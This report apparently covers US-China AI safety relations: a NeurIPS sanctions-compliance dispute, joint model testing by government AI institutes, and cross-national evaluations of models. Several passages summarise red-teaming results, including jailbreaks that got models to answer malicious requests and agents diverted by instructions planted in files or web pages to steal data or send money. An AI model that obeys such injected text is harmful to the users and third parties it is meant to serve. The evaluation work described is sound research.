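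The order may also change how companies prepare for the next one. National Law Review advised firms to find out which employees and contractors are foreign nationals and which of their systems send requests to the newest models. A laboratory with these records could keep its American staff working during another order. It could also exclude its foreign staff more easily, and a cautious manager might keep them off sensitive models before any order arrives.

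### The NeurIPS rule and the wrong list

NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers more than it used to. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China.

On 23 March 2026 the California-based foundation that runs the conference published its handbook for the December meeting. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that under the new policy the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference had previously banned only submissions from organisations on the SDN list. UDN's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* ("Top AI Conference Refuses Papers from Sanctioned Institutions, Several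 Chinese Societies Protest") explains that the conference had also usually dealt with such cases one by one after accepting a paper, whereas the new handbook made eligibility a condition of submission.

The organisers' main mistake was a handbook link to a search tool that covers more lists than the original clause named. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the clause as naming the SDN list and anyone affiliated with an organisation on it. The tool, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), covers several other lists, which OFAC says include foreigners who evade sanctions, banks with restricted access to the American financial system, and Chinese military companies.

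The list of Chinese military companies caused most of the trouble. The current version has its own code in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*. Americans may not trade the publicly traded securities of companies on the list, but they don't have to cut off all dealings with them, according to Sanctions Checklist's *OFAC Sanctions List*, an unofficial guide. The trading ban plainly doesn't cover reviewing a company's research paper.

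| List | Main restriction on Americans | In the linked tool? | Did it require NeurIPS to refuse papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Almost all dealings | Yes | Yes, as the organisers read the law |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Trading in their securities | Yes | No |
| Entity List | Exporting specified items without a licence | Not in OFAC's description | No, since published papers are outside the export rules |

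The new policy excluded the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, among others, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*. They were probably in the tool because of the military-industrial list. Some Chinese-language coverage, including the UDN article, said they were on the SDN list. That is hard to reconcile with Baptista's account, because the conference's old rule already banned papers from organisations on that list, so a return to that rule would not have helped the two companies.

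On the search page, OFAC strongly recommends checking the code beside each result, because the code shows how to treat a match. Someone who searches for Huawei and ignores the code learns that the company is on a sanctions list but not that the listing concerns its securities. The handbook made this mistake easy by linking to the whole tool. A magazine article, *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, notes that American limits on business with such organisations do not cover academic publishing or conferences.

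### The boycott and the reversal

The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March. It asked Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a similar boycott the next day.

The protest extended beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to a listed institution, announced that she would not review for the conference that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

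On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, a large federation of scientific societies, added financial penalties in its *Statement* (2026). It would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, and applicants for its projects could not use papers from that conference as representative achievements. It would still recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies assessed them.

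NeurIPS soon reversed the policy and returned to refusing papers only from organisations on the SDN list. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised for linking to a tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). The boycott clearly put pressure on the organisers, but their explanation is also believable, because the clause and its link did not match. The protest may just have alerted them to the mistake.

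### Earlier disputes over editing and peer review

OFAC also reversed a restriction on scientific publishing in 2004. The original ruling would have required journals to get government permission before editing papers by authors in countries under American embargo. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many journals, to continue peer-reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter.

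That decision concerned countries under embargo, so it does not settle whether NeurIPS may review a paper from an organisation on the SDN list, but it does suggest that the organisers had good reason to ask. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have mentioned whether they had sought an exemption. Co-writing a paper with a listed organisation would be riskier than reviewing one, since the American co-author would be contributing new work.

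After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, the IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the restriction soon afterwards, when the department clarified that the rules were less strict than the society had feared. The government didn't have to relax a ruling of its own, as it had in 2004. Reviewers see unpublished work, which may explain the IEEE's caution, but the export rules' exclusion for publication already covers ordinary manuscripts under review, so the restriction was probably unnecessary.

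### What lasted after the apology

The Chinese response outlasted the American rule. In April The Wire China reported that the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviewing in earlier years told the magazine that many colleagues would not submit because they feared seeming "politically incorrect" at home. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors' institutions had different constraints. These individual accounts do not show how far Chinese submissions fell.

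National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive. More competitive Chinese conferences could make it harder for safety researchers from the two countries to find each other's work, particularly if the best Chinese papers begin to appear at meetings few Americans attend.

The conference's guidance is still not very clear. As of November 2026, NeurIPS (2026) has cut the handbook's section on institutional eligibility to one line, which refers readers to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". But the Treasury maintains the SDN list, so an author at a Chinese company could easily look in the wrong place.

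### Over-compliance in the two cases

Both institutions restricted more people than their instructions required. Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't separate them from foreigners in time. NeurIPS misjudged which institutions the law covered, though it had time to work this out.

Lawyers call this *over-compliance*, and institutions have strong incentives for it. A conference risks a penalty if it reviews a paper it should have refused, whereas the author bears most of the harm if it refuses a paper it could have reviewed. OFAC adds to this caution by warning that relying on its search tool does not limit liability. A university deciding whether to let a Chinese partner join a safety test faces a similar choice. The boycott changed the incentives for NeurIPS, which then risked losing reviewers, papers and standing in China because of its mistake. A small research group that loses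 a foreign partner can seldom exert such pressure.

The wider NeurIPS rule probably did not prevent anyone from submitting a paper, since submissions were not due until May. But it made Chinese researchers less confident that the conference would remain open to them, and an apology did not fully restore that confidence. The Anthropic order did interrupt work, but access returned as soon as the government reversed its decision.

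A joint project can guard against a mistake like NeurIPS's by checking exactly what each list forbids and asking the responsible agency when the answer is unclear. These checks would not have helped Anthropic's foreign staff or AISI, because the order did apply to them and only the government could restore their access.

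## Joint tests by government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which probably lost access to two American models during the June 2026 order, belongs to a network of government institutes that have tested models together since late 2024. These joint tests are the closest thing American and Chinese scientists have to a working example. Although the network's members are on friendly terms, they have had trouble getting the same score from the same model.

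### The network and its members

Institutes and government offices from ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not one of them. While the network was forming, it was unclear whether China would join its meetings and tests, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

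The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members had renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and Britain had become its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" but describes the joint work quite well, since most of it has been about how to measure models. The American institute, CAISI (2026), said it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

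### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot. The institutes' experts met every week. They used public *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. The American institute ran a benchmark in 14 languages. All three institutes reported scores on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0).

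| Score out of 100 | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, Singapore and the United States gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes exchanged their code and the model's answers to find out why. They traced the differences to the limits they had set on the length of the model's output and to the way their programs picked the final answer out of its text. If the program misses a correct answer, the model gets no credit. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

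The gap in the reading scores came instead from differences in prompting. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. No team had made a mistake, but the American score was 9.4 points above the British one. Both teams had estimated a margin of error of less than half a point, which evidently did not account for the choice of prompt. As one remedy, the institutes tried reporting a range of scores from different prompts instead of a single number.

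### A test of safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model graded the answers, and human graders from the institutes checked its grades.

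Human graders disagreed with the model grader on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. Often the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the model grader rated the answer acceptable because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model explained what the test would require and recommended asking a lawyer. The model grader rated this answer acceptable, but the human grader disagreed.

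Translation also caused problems. The software that translated prompts into Cantonese kept mixing in Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct much of the text. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts about malicious use no longer worked as tests. American and Chinese graders would probably disagree more often about what counts as harmful, especially about political speech.

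### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested *agents*, models that plan and carry out a task using software tools. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest so far. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

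*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts in detail. For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in English and translated them into eight languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to steal data or send money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was risky because it was vague, for example when several people shared the recipient's name. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

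Singapore ran the tests on a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Human graders from the institutes and two other models then judged the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. On average across the languages, the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 per cent.

The model graders did worse than in the second exercise, although the tasks and models were different. One disagreed with people in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether it is safe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some always chose pass or fail, while others were quicker to mark a case as unclassifiable.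 The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1 per cent in the report's chapter by Canada and 60 per cent in the one by France, perhaps because the two teams handled the unclassifiable cases differently.

Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because the tools are computer code. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool may fail, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but could not finish it. The team attributed this to weak ability rather than better safeguards, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as the models became more capable.

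In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models, labelled E and F, hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. Forty professional-level puzzles came from CAISI's version of the benchmark Cybench, and 79 came from Intercode, which proved much easier. The institutes first attempted each puzzle ten times with the same settings to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each institute then varied different settings and kept the rest fixed.

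*Temperature* controls how random a model's output is. When it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent. Model F's score hardly changed, possibly because its other settings already limited the randomness. The report's summary mixes up the two models on this point, and UK AISI's shorter account repeats the error.

Other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. When they doubled the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million *tokens* (words or parts of words), the agents solved almost no additional puzzles. Telling the agents to reason in a particular way lowered some scores by several points, but the effect was not statistically significant.

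The number of attempts matters more, because an agent may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. Model F did this on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles. It therefore looks much more capable if testers count every puzzle it solved at least once than if they average all its attempts. Its Intercode results became more certain over the first five attempts, but another five made them only slightly more so.

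Some attempts failed because of problems with the tests rather than the models' limitations. A search of the Intercode records for error messages found signs of technical problems in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed a file, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

The institutes divided up the settings, so the exercise is better evidence of what changes a score than of how much institutes disagree when they work separately. The 2024 pilot gives a more direct comparison.

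### The procedure agreed in July 2026

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance treats getting answers from a model and grading those answers as separate steps. Testers should always use the same grading criteria and the same graders. They may vary prompts and settings between models if the purpose is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

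Testers who improve their prompts by trial and error should use different questions for the final score, because the prompts may fit the questions they were tuned on and make the score too high. The guidance suggests exploring with a handful of questions, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the set and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

| Cause of disagreement | Evidence from the exercises | Remedy |
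|---|---|---|
| Reading of answers, limits on length | 6.5-point gap in maths | Small trial runs, full records, a note of the exact code version |
| Effort spent on prompts | 9.4-point gap in reading | A record of every change, separate questions for tuning |
| Temperature and similar settings | Model E's fall on Intercode | Record and justify each setting |
| Number of attempts | 45 puzzles that Model F solved only sometimes | Several attempts, with a clear rule for combining them |
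| Model graders | Disagreement with people in 23 to 28 per cent of agent tasks | Comparison with human grades on a sample |
| Translation | Names that differed between task and tool | Human review, as Seah and colleagues advise |

The remedies come from the 2026 guidance, except for the advice on translation. The guidance also warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in different ways, some of which weaken it. Testers should therefore check their early results against published scores before beginning the full test.

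The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents or how to interpret results, though it says many of its practices apply to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members plan to work on agents next. The network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise, so there is no public evidence yet that institutes following the procedure get more similar scores.

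The members have also not settled how much to share with each other. They agreed in San Diego that evaluation reports should let others repeat the work, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and what to withhold as an open question. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold test sets on weapons and hacking, as well as details of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

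### American and British tests before release

The American and British institutes have gone further than the wider network because AI companies let them test models before release. Their governments signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after launch. Late that year, the two institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Bucknall and colleagues classify this joint testing as collaboration. However, the institutes ran separate, complementary tests on Claude, so much of the work was closer to coordination.

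This arrangement requires permission from the company and both governments. If the testers question the model through the company's service, the company can keep the weights and training methods private. The institutes also have reason to keep their questions about weapons secret from the company and the public.

CAISI and AISI have also written a paper together on how to analyse test records, a practice the network's guidance recommends. This kind of work doesn't require access to an unreleased model.

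### Which parts would work between rivals

An American and a Chinese institute could repeat the 2024 pilot fairly easily, because it used an open-weight model and public benchmarks. If they published their code and the model's answers, they would not need an export licence or visas.

The later exercises relied more on trust. Singapore ran the main tests of safeguards and of fraud and leaks, and the other institutes graded the answers it sent them. Australia and Japan repeated some of the 2025 language tests, but the graders mostly had to accept that the answers came from the stated model with the stated settings. A rival would want to run the tests itself. The two sides still could not expect identical answers, because a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero. They would have to agree in advance on how large a difference to tolerate.

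The reading test shows that a government could make its model look less dangerous by putting little effort into the prompts and truthfully reporting the low score. If the model is open-weight, the other side can tune the prompts itself, and both can accept the higher score if it holds up on unseen questions. If the model is closed, the other side depends on the developer for access and may never find out how the model would have scored with better prompts.

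Finding the cause of a disagreement may be harder still. The three institutes explained their maths scores only after reading each other's code and the model's answers. In a test of hacking ability, the model's answers might include a working attack on real software. Neither government would want to hand that over, so two rivals might be unable to find out why their scores differ.

### China's counterpart

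China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The association's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It appeared in an official list of summit events as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. According to DigiChina, CnAISDA describes its role as representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions abroad.

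Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, consider the association's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI, but say that it faces substantial challenges at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits the association with bringing together leading experts but doubts how much influence they will have. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the association hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

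These activities suggest the association could be a partner for discussion, but they show little about its ability to run tests. There appears to be no public record of a joint test between a Chinese institution and the AI institute of Singapore, Britain or another network member, though the governments might not announce one. The network has tested models in Mandarin twice without a Chinese institute, and Western institutes have tested published Chinese models on their own.

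## Testing a rival's models without meeting its scientists

If a developer has published a model's weights, a rival country can test the model without the developer's help. The testers download the files, run the model on their own or rented chips, and send it questions. They don't need visas or the developer's permission. American export rules don't prevent this either, since an American who downloads a Chinese model sends nothing to China. American institutes can even test models from a company on the Entity List.

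Testers working alone still have to check that they are running the model properly. In April 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, ran a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. According to CAISI (2026), it then reproduced one of the company's published results, on a science test called GPQA-Diamond. When American, British and Singaporean testers disagreed in 2024, they could read each other's code. CAISI had no such contact with DeepSeek, so matching a published score was the nearest substitute.

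### CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI had already evaluated three older DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) in September 2025. It compared them with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private tests that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. When CAISI also used a common *jailbreak*, wording that gets around a model's training to refuse requests, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions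 planted to divert them from their task.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI and administers the export controls on China, and the president had directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the choice of tests favoured American models.

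CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. An article on CryptoRank pointed out that the comparison used the prices of the companies' online services, although anyone can run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, and that DeepSeek had just cut its prices by more than half. Running a large model on one's own machines also costs money, which weakens the first point. The price cut shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. In May 2026 CAISI found V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CAISI publishes only what suits its minister.

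Answers to political questions are harder to score objectively than hacking puzzles, which have one right answer. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but American officials decided what counted as misleading, and a Chinese institute would hardly accept their list. A later CAISI test, from late 2025, is more informative because it compares one model's answers in two languages. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when asked in English.

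### How CAISI arrives at an eight-month lag

CAISI's headline finding on V4 was that it trailed the best American models by about eight months. To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing, *item response theory*. It gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

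*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

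DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with models only about two months old. The two sides had mostly chosen different tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | Public |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 97% | Public |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | CAISI only |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | Limited |
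| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | Built by CAISI from a university's puzzles |

DeepSeek's V4 does well on the public tests and badly on the restricted ones. The restricted tests are probably the better guide to ability, since developers can train on public questions. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. But DeepSeek cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI has not yet published a full description of it, so the company cannot check the 44 per cent result.

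The eight-month figure is also less precise than it sounds. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, but in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, it tested V4 on only one benchmark each. For hacking, it ran V4 on a subset of the tasks and estimated the rest of the score using the model above.

### Britain's study of Chinese models and hacking

In July 2026 UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only on hacking. In the first part, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those for a specialist with ten years' experience. In the second, they attacked simulated computer networks. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break into completely,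 which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both were further behind on the networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, while V4 fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker American model seven months older than V4. AISI concluded that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

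These lags look shorter than CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4, but CAISI averaged over five fields. V4's poor result on the networks also suggests that its lag there was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

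A lag in months can also be misleading. GLM-5.2 was described as four months behind because it matched a model from February. By the time it appeared in June, American developers had released two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. So the gap in ability may have grown even though the lag in months shrank.

A test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion. AISI and CAISI evaluated it together and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after its release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.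 In tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

The institutes ran only some of their usual tests on K3 because they tested it before they could download it and had to rely on someone else's hosting. In the same comparison, the American closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, to show the most they could do. Outsiders can't switch off a closed model's safeguards in this way unless its developer cooperates.

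### Chinese tests of American models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has tested American and Chinese models side by side at least twice. The first study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven kinds of risk in 18 models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. They found no model past a red line, and none past the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were past the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most were also past it for biological and chemical risks.

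They ran most of the open models on eight Nvidia A100 chips. They used the developers' online services for all the closed models, and also for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama, probably because these open models were too large. R1-0528 has 685 billion parameters, which take up 685 gigabytes even at one byte each, and eight A100s hold at most 640 gigabytes. Open weights are of limited use to an institute without enough chips to run them.

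The second study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on 32 simulated hacking targets. Seventeen had a single known flaw. Seven were groups of machines with either several vulnerable computers or a mix of vulnerable and safe ones. Five required the model to break into one machine to reach the next, and three sat behind up-to-date defensive software. A model passed if it succeeded in any of five attempts, and the harder categories counted for more relative to their size.

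| Model | Developer's country | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | China | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.153 |
| Grok-4 | United States | 0.012 |

This broadly agrees with the American and British finding that the best American models are better at hacking. Lutnick took such scores as a sign of American strength, but in a study of risk they mean that the American models are more dangerous. Either government can use this result to support its argument, which may make it easier for both to accept.

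The study's text contradicts its results table. According to the text, no model got past the defensive software, but the table lists one success out of three each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, MiniMax's score falls to about 0.09, below most of the others, while the top two keep their places. Liu and colleagues also describe the weakest model as scoring 0.075, but their table has two lower scores. A colleague with access to the records could resolve these discrepancies in an afternoon.

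Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, an ongoing comparison of AI models. At its launch in 2025, the platform covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and assessed the risks of cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. Its report for early 2026, announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

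Concordia describes the platform as independent, but it also works with some of the organisations concerned. It wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai studies with the laboratory, and in November 2026 it published another, for open-weight models, with Z.ai. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three Z.ai employees among its eight contributors. This work may make Chinese developers safer, but it gives Concordia a relationship to declare when it rates one of Z.ai's GLM models, much as CAISI has one with the Commerce Department.

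### One DeepSeek model, two sets of scores

CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both tested R1-0528 on Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles and on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge, not risk, but it helps explain the difference between their Cybench results.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 on Cybench | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| R1-0528 on MMLU-Pro | 83.6% | 89.0% |
| Best American model on Cybench | 22.5% (o4-mini and two Claude models) | 73.5% (GPT-5) |

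The American government gave the Chinese model the higher score on both tests, so national bias is an unlikely explanation. Luck could account for part of the Cybench gap. The Shanghai evaluators tried each of the 40 puzzles once, so each success was worth 2.5 points, and the gap is about four puzzles. CAISI presumably averaged several attempts, because its score of 35.5 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of puzzles.

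The limits on the agent probably mattered more. Shanghai used Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and stopped the model after 30 messages. Many of the recorded failures were attempts that ran out of messages. CAISI also used Inspect, with a simple agent, to test V4 in 2026, but it allowed a million tokens for each hacking task. If it allowed a similar number in 2025, R1-0528 had much more time to find an answer. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap there, and the set-ups must have differed on that test too. Shanghai reached the model through an online service and took some of its general scores from an existing leaderboard.

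The rankings differ more sharply than the scores. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came first on Cybench in Shanghai's table, one puzzle ahead of the best American models, but below all three American models listed in CAISI's. No American model appears in both comparisons. The Shanghai laboratory finished testing on 10 July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Opus 4. Both rankings may therefore be accurate, with R1-0528 level with the American models that Shanghai tested and well behind the ones that CAISI tested.

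The two institutes could settle most of this without meeting by publishing their settings and the model's answers, as the network of AI institutes now recommends.

### Unequal access to closed models

American testers can download most of the leading Chinese models, but not Alibaba's Qwen3-max or ByteDance's Doubao, which are closed. Chinese testers can download gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but the strongest American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. Shanghai AI Laboratory still reached GPT, Claude and Gemini models through the companies' official interfaces. Such testing depends on access that the companies can end at any time, and in June 2026 the US government ended all foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

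Even with access, a Chinese tester can examine a closed model only from outside. The developer may filter requests, block answers or replace the model without notice. Grok-4's score of 0.012 could mean that it is bad at hacking, that it refused, or that it worked badly with the laboratory's software. Testers can run an open model themselves, which rules out the developer's filters, and can often train it not to refuse. AISI overcame V4's occasional refusals just by asking again.

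### When a test looks like copying

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models without permission by *distillation*. A company that distils a model sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The tests above include models from five of the six.

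The White House had made a similar accusation in April, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so earlier in the year. The September advisory gave more detail, describing networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk queries and prompts designed to extract the models' hidden reasoning. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this activity.

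AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry's reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the more damaging part of the charge. The agencies have not shown how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's separate figures, on campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, do not measure this either.

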